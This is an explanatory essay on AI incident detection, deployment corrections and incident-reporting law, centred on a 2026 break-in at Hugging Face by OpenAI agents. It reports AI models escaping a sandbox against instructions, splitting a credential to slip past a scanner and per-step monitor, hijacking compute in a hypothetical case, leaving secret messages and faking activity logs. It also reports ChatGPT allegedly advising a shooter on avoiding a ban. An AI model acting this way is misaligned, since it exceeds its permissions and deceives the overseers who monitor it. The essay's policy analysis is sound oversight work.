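Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, do not expect a clear warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, argues that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any earlier disaster would almost certainly come from a much less capable system, so people could reasonably say it proved nothing about superintelligence. On this view, *a* may be high, but the precursors are of the wrong kind. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act on the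 warnings they already have.

The campaigner Holly Elmore raises a different objection in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), which attacks the hope that a disaster will win easy support for AI safety. She thinks people who don't already understand the danger will misread the disaster or blame something else. The investigators in Oregon made this kind of mistake when they blamed the town's poisoning on bad kitchen hygiene, because that is what usually causes food poisoning.

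The Hugging Face break-in tested some of these predictions. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026. Two days later, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The bill would give this power to the Department of Homeland Security (Sweezy, *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, 2026). By September, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

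Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that one of those senators, the Republican Josh Hawley, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings that AI threatens human existence. Because he connected the incident to that larger danger, it closely fits the definition of a warning shot. It also shows that politicians can respond to a failure that has killed no one.

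The sceptics can cite the response to the breach. Hawley chaired a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, which might make them more careful but would be of little use after a catastrophe. The day before the hearing, an advocacy group had sued OpenAI, asking a court to bar its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI accepted that the breach was serious but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". It had released the more capable GPT-6 Astra six weeks after disclosing the break-in, though with tighter security.

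The best evidence for the sceptics comes from inside the companies. OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that the test could continue, and Anthropic at first blamed its own incidents mainly on operational mistakes. Specialists with access to the logs still preferred the ordinary explanation, so members of the public, who have less information, may too.

The incidents can't show whether a superintelligent system would give any warning, because none of the models was superintelligent. But engineers can learn from a small failure even if it doesn't change any votes in Congress. Both companies did so when they tested newer safeguards on the old records.

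Reported incidents also reveal more about hacking than about biology. A hacking victim can detect the intrusion and tell the public, as Hugging Face did. When a group tries and fails to grow a pathogen, there is no victim to report it, and the people best placed to notice may be neighbours bothered by the smell.

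## What can be done once an incident is detected?

Once a developer recognises an incident, it must decide how much of the model to restrict, for whom and for how long. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into containment, which limits the immediate damage, and remediation, which removes the cause. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, closing the account is containment, and retraining the model to stop producing such designs is remediation. If the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, but remediation is still worthwhile because it makes it harder for the next person to get one.

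### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of deployment correction, which a developer can combine.

| Correction | Examples | Harm it can stop | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Banning an account; serving only approved customers | Further use by people the developer has identified | Advice those people already have |
| Limiting frequency | Capping requests per hour | Harm that depends on volume, such as automated fraud | A single dangerous answer |
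| Restricting capabilities or features | Filtering answers; shortening how much text the model can consider at once | Tasks that need the missing feature | Software and designs that people have already made with it |
| Restricting purposes | Forbidding high-stakes uses; cutting off web browsing and other tools | Accidents in dangerous settings | Damage the model has already done there |
| Shutting the model down | Withdrawing it from sale; deleting it | All further use through the developer's service | Copies of the files that other people hold |

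The missile developers in Yemen had a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude, so it still worked after the ban on their accounts. Training a model to refuse is also an incomplete fix, because it usually teaches the model to avoid dangerous answers but leaves the underlying ability in place. A new jailbreak may bring the answers back.

A harmless case shows how quickly a model's work can spread. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit entries on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then submitted its method. OpenAI quickly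 closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and a string of later record-setting entries credited it, including one from a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7. If the method had been a recipe for a toxin, no restriction on OpenAI's model could have undone its release.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot apply most of these corrections, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that a cloud provider hosting the model could identify the customer running it and switch the model off.

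### Who decides, and on what evidence

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what would trigger a response. In their biological weapons example, the trigger is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a new dangerous pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires the same skills to design. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous model until the problem is fixed.

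Some decisions have to be automatic because there is little time for people to confer. In 2012, a fault in Knight Capital's trading software cost the firm $440 million in under an hour. Other decisions need human judgement because no trigger anticipated the problem. A hypothetical case in the same paper involves both kinds of decision. Model D, which a customer has asked to develop an antiviral drug, secretly hijacks other customers' requests to get more computing power. About 15% of its answers are irrelevant to the question between 1 and 2 a.m., rising to about 30% an hour later. An automatic rule closes the service to all but essential customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory.

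That rule would be slower than it looks. Only about a tenth of the wrong answers reach a person who could complain, and the rest go straight into other software. If 15% of all answers were wrong, at most 1.5% could draw complaints. Complaints would reach 3% only if about 30% of answers were wrong and everyone who saw one complained.

By 5 a.m. the security team has noticed that the stray answers all concern biology. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down, as the company's response plan allows. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar but less obvious choice in June 2026, when they advised that the hacking test could continue. O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing from Toyota, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. This works best if stopping causes little disruption and workers aren't punished for stopping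 the line by mistake.

It can be better to observe an incident before stopping it. Security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who it is and how to keep it out. Similarly, a developer that immediately bans a suspicious user may lose its best chance to learn what that person is planning.

### What safety frameworks require after an incident

A developer that discovers a dangerous use should also ask whether its original risk assessment was wrong. The leading companies' frameworks are less definite about this than about testing new models.

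Under the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic adds an extra analysis to its regular risk reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. An incident does not itself trigger this analysis, though one inside the company might lead Anthropic to that conclusion about an internal model. If customers reveal a new danger in a model already on sale, the analysis can wait for the next regular report, which could be months away. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board. Anthropic also has a separate compliance plan for California, which describes how it would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety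 Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, deals with incidents more directly, in a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* explains that automated monitors, employees and users can raise an alarm, and that a response team then looks for the root cause and contains the damage. OpenAI also considers at least every six months whether to update its report on each model, and must do so if the model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Neither condition clearly covers an incident that reveals an ability the model has had since its release.

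OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version of the framework, in which a group of internal safety leaders recommends safeguards and the company's leadership decides. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework.

Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes Google DeepMind's framework as more formal than the other two, with additions to the safety case linking evaluation to deployment. Version 3.0 of the framework, from 2025, provides for changes to the safety case if monitoring after release makes them necessary. This provision comes closest to reopening an assessment because of an incident, although Google DeepMind decides what is necessary. A firmer rule would set a deadline after a serious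 incident, such as the 30 days Anthropic allows for a risky internal model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a US government restriction led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from every customer. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that on 12 June the government suspended access to the models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic said it could be sure of complying only by disabling the models for everyone.

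The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. The government's reasons are unclear. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, writes that the department had reviewed national security concerns. According to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, nobody had told Anthropic the reason for the controls, which came after the Pentagon decided to label the company a supply chain risk.

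The episode shows that a company can withdraw a leading model from all its customers and bring it back within weeks. It is much weaker evidence that a company would do so by choice, because Anthropic was obeying an order. No publicly known incident had prompted the order.

It also shows how a narrow restriction can turn into a shutdown. The order applied to one group of users, but Anthropic had no sure way to exclude only them, so American customers lost the models too, regardless of how they had used them. Anyone who had built a product on either model had to switch to another one or wait, without knowing for how long. A developer that verifies who its customers are before an emergency can restrict far fewer of them during one.

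### When to tell the police

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) reports that five of them were pupils. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and banned the account in June 2025, but had not told the police.

OpenAI said after the shooting that it referred users to the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the account had not met this threshold. If so, OpenAI noticed the danger and acted on it, but too weakly. Banning a user protects the company's service but does little to protect the people that user may want to hurt, because the user can still hurt them without ChatGPT.

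The ban did not end the attacker's use of ChatGPT, since OpenAI found a second account after the shooting. *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (MobileSyrup, 2026) says that the chatbot gave tips on avoiding another ban. This claim comes from an investigation that Mother Jones published in September, which The Tyee also ran as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). The Canadian Press notes that the investigation does not disclose its sources. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman was still seeking answers from the company.

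Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its threshold for referring users to the police. A user would no longer need to have described the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI said it would have referred the banned account under the new rules, and it promised a direct line to the Canadian police. British Columbia still sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, despite a public apology from Sam Altman, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

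The new threshold is easier to defend than the old one, because a person planning a murder has no reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen. But it will also catch more people who would never hurt anyone. Suppose a company bans 1,000 people a year for violent conversations and one of them later attacks somebody. If it referred them all to the police, officers would investigate 999 people who were writing fiction, venting or unwell. Some of those investigations could do harm, and people in distress might stop confiding in anything that could report them. A referral can't guarantee safety either, since the police would still have to decide what to do about someone who had committed no crime.

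A sensible middle course would be for trained staff to review the whole account, look for the person's other accounts, and refer cases where violent intentions persist, even if the plan is vague. A user who returns after a ban for violent content should get a second review, because returning is new evidence.

### Customers, competitors and false alarms

The most practical objection to restricting a model is that customers come to depend on it. Withdrawing a model that an ambulance service uses to assign crews could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers agree on fallbacks with such customers beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and write the right to restrict a model into their contracts. They add that in some settings, like decisions about launching nuclear weapons, keeping AI out is safer than planning for its failure.

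Exempting essential customers is also risky, because attackers might break into the exempt accounts and carry on. In another of the paper's invented cases, a company withdraws its model completely for this reason. Customers' dependence on a model grows with time, so Microsoft's quick removal of its chatbot Tay is weak evidence of how readily a company would withdraw a model that thousands of businesses had built into their products.

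Competition is a harder problem, because a cautious company may lose customers to a careless one whose model may pose the same danger. O'Brien and colleagues propose common standards, shared information about threats, and an insurance pool to cover part of a company's losses when it must withdraw a model. Changes to Anthropic's policy suggest that these measures are not yet enough. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to safeguards regardless of what other developers did. The current version drops that commitment, on the grounds that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections.

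This argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a short one. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and still released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI also estimates that its new internal monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, which is substantial but evidently bearable.

False alarms are a reason to match the response to the evidence. If pausing a service for an hour costs $1 million and letting a real attack continue for that hour costs $500 million, pausing is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 in 500. But staff who have seen hundreds of false alarms will probably expect the next one to be false too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering some answers, and a high one for a shutdown.

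Privacy matters most when a correction depends on identifying a person. A ban or a police referral usually requires someone to read a particular customer's conversations, but capping requests or removing a feature for everyone does not. A developer worried about a capability rather than one user can often choose these less intrusive measures, though they inconvenience everybody.

### Turning an incident into a test

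The model that entered the NanoGPT contest misbehaved in other ways that OpenAI's release tests had not covered. In one task it tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. A monitor that judged each step separately could have missed this. OpenAI paused the model, which only a limited group inside the company was using, and built new tests from these failures.

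OpenAI also changed the model and its safeguards. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to remember them better. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has checked it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and reports that better results on the new tests coincided with safer behaviour in real use.

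A replay needs to be repeated many times, because a model doesn't do the same thing every time. A model that misbehaves in 5% of replays has about a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row even if the developer has fixed nothing. The developer would need 59 clean replays to bring that chance below 5%. The developer should also vary the situation and keep some versions out of training, or the model may learn to avoid one particular trick and find another.

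After an incident, the developer can build a test for a danger that was missing from the evaluators' list and run it on every new model. Other companies can do the same if the developer shares the test. Anthropic, for example, now uses drone simulations to measure a kind of weapons work that its earlier release tests left out.

A fix works only where the developer applies it. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. A week before that statement, its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. The statement can still be accurate, because OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every run in which a model used tools, as the company acknowledged in August.

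## What must be reported to governments, and what do the rules leave out?

The public knows about the Hugging Face break-in because both companies chose to describe it. California, where OpenAI is based, has had an incident reporting law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), since January 2026, but state officials concluded that the break-in fell below its threshold. Because of how the law is worded, a company may not have to report a serious failure.

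### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
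2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

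The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report can be short. It gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the confidential portal, which members of the public can also use to file reports.

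Both deadlines start at discovery, so they don't shorten the detection delay. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered its model's false murder tip in late September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline, or come close, despite the 81-day delay.

Very little of what developers report will become public, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, according to the full reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack. Only a few companies train models this large, so officials may have to remove much of the useful detail from a striking case to hide which company it came from.

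### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The text clearly supports him on the first three clauses.

The first clause requires a death or injury after interference with a model's weights. OpenAI's agents stole credentials and internal data, but nobody was hurt. The second clause comes closer to applying, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded OpenAI's control. But the only customer content they reached was five datasets, which is nowhere near $1 billion of damage. OpenAI also lost control of its models, which the third clause covers, but again nobody was injured.

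The fourth clause is more debatable because it doesn't require harm. The agents left each other secret messages and, according to Mission Local, faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion more broadly and says it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

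Legislators chose to define incidents this narrowly. An analysis by the California Assembly lists an amendment that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The law's whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, uses a different definition that includes thefts of model weights that lead to property damage. The reporting duty covers such thefts only if they lead to death or injury.

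SB 53 also leaves out most of the misuse that Anthropic has found. The guided rocket in Yemen would not count because conventional weapons aren't on the law's list. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a gang that supervised a model closely could do billions of dollars of damage, arguably without triggering a report.

Even when an incident qualifies, the state depends on the developer to report it. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, which leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena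 amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since subpoenaed OpenAI, but he was investigating an attack that the company had already made public.

### Rules elsewhere

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. China's Interim Measures for generative AI mainly address illegal content and illegal use.

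The US federal government has no equivalent law. But in October 2026, a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance for incidents during training and evaluation.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses? | Internal testing? | In force in December 2026? |
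|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police and similar authorities in the 24-hour cases | Only under the deception clause | Yes, except deception that a test was designed to elicit | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | No, from January 2027 |
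| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No | Yes, if the incident is serious enough | Yes, though signing the code is voluntary |
| China, Interim Measures | Illegal content, or users breaking the law | Promptly | The relevant authorities | No | No, only services offered to the public | Yes |
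| US federal guidance | An agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls | None that binds | NIST, NSA and CISA | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |

The Hugging Face break-in easily fits the federal definition. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. The guidance also covers near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition of a control incident excludes incidents caused mainly by an attacker's instructions, so it wouldn't cover a criminal who jailbreaks a model.

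OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an outside investigation or oblige developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. Other companies may therefore learn nothing from an incident reported to the EU.

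These rules also depend heavily on the developer or service provider knowing what happened, which is a poor assumption for open-weight models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's new regulation by calling for independent reporting on open models and agents. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that open models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. SB 53 encourages reports about models below its computing threshold but doesn't require them.

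### Harm that builds up gradually

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, April 2026) examined whether the criteria in such rules would detect the incidents they are meant to catch. It combined ideas from AI law and other industries into a framework of eight criteria, then applied it to ten cases. Five cases qualified for international escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three qualified for neither. Ten cases can't establish how often a rule will fail, and other assessors might have judged them differently, but the exercise revealed two structural weaknesses in existing laws.

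One gap is that the laws judge each incident separately. When people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, it produced about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while millions together reach four or five. SB 53 has the same problem because it refers to "a single incident". If a model stole $2,000 from each of a million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. EU rules already require banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

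The other weakness is that the laws are designed for events with a beginning and an end, but some harm is continuous. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show what Gomez and colleagues describe as risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This pattern has no particular start date. If companies had to report it whenever it existed, they would be reporting constantly, but without such a requirement regulators would never hear about it.

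Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing tolerance-based monitoring from finance. Banks expect some fraud, so they measure the usual level and escalate when losses exceed an agreed limit. AI developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and report abnormal changes in their rate, severity or distribution.

Suppose ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, 0.07% of them (490,000) show these signs, and OpenAI must report any rise of more than 10% above that baseline. If an update then makes the model more willing to agree with delusions and the rate rises to 0.09% (630,000 people), OpenAI would have to report the 29% increase, even though no single conversation would have qualified. With so many users, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

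If the rate grew by 2% a month and OpenAI reset the baseline every month, it would never have to report anything, even though the rate would be 27% higher after a year. A regulator would need to keep the baseline fixed and check that OpenAI hadn't changed the classifier that does the counting. It would also need to set an absolute limit, because otherwise a high but steady rate would pass unnoticed.

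Tolerances work badly for rare and extreme harm. If a developer normally finds two serious attempts a month to get help with a biological weapon, it would find four or more in about one month in seven by chance alone. Waiting for a trend would be reckless anyway. Gomez and colleagues want such cases escalated immediately, whether or not harm has followed, much as the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report a single case of smallpox.

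Their own framework also has a gap. It excludes the Tumbler Ridge shooting because they judged that OpenAI's system had been a possible way to detect the attacker, not a cause of the attack. The later investigation alleging that ChatGPT had advised the attacker might change that judgement. But even on the original facts, a company had seen a warning and not passed it on, and a reporting duty could correct that failure with fairly little effort.

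### Proposals since July 2026

Several of the new proposals focus on the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that followed OpenAI's disclosure in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

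The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, this might include criminal misuse, which developers don't intend either. The order would also have to come in time, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until a week after the attack ended. By then, an order could at most have sped up the shutdown of the remaining copies of the research model.

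California is considering a similar power. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required a kill switch and annual outside audits. He revived the shutdown idea in an executive order this September, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, independent testing during training as well as before deployment, wider incident reporting, and authority to order an immediate shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

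The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Independent testing during training could help the state learn of incidents that a developer overlooks or does not report. Wider reporting will help only if the new definition includes events that hurt nobody.

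In August OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, for instance by requiring developers to monitor advanced models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request addresses a gap in the law, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed. It would also impose on competitors a burden that OpenAI has already accepted.

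*Trust but Verify* focuses more on making the existing law work. The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules, and urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. By that measure, the law's first year has been disappointing, because the year's best-known incident did not have to be reported.

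### Should near misses count?

Companies can reasonably want narrow reporting duties, because a detailed report could expose trade secrets or reveal to attackers which defences failed. SB 53's confidentiality rules address much of this risk, but each additional agency that holds a report could leak it.

Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that expects this may write less down or classify fewer events as incidents. GovAI therefore recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and honestly. One version would stop a regulator from using an early report as evidence for a fine, but victims could still sue using other evidence. Aviation investigators already examine near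 misses without seeking to assign blame.

A broad duty to report could also leave officials with too many trivial reports, but a precise duty is difficult to draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after it passed, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The volume may still be manageable. If ten developers each reported 50 near misses a month and an analyst spent three hours on each, the work would take 18,000 hours a year, or about ten full-time staff, which is a small cost for a government. The bigger danger is that officials would leave an important report unread among thousands of routine ones, so they would need to sort reports by severity as they arrived.

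OpenAI's experience is a good argument for accepting that drawback. The alert on 27 June, after which staff let the hacking test continue, was at least a near miss. A 72-hour deadline for reporting it would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the day after the break-in began.

A government might have done nothing with the report, and OpenAI's staff might not have recognised the event as a near miss. But the staff would have had to explain in writing why it was safe to continue, and someone more senior might have read the explanation. When a near miss involves a model that has already got round its controls, a short report within three days would be more useful than a full one after two weeks. Developers could report less serious near misses in monthly batches.
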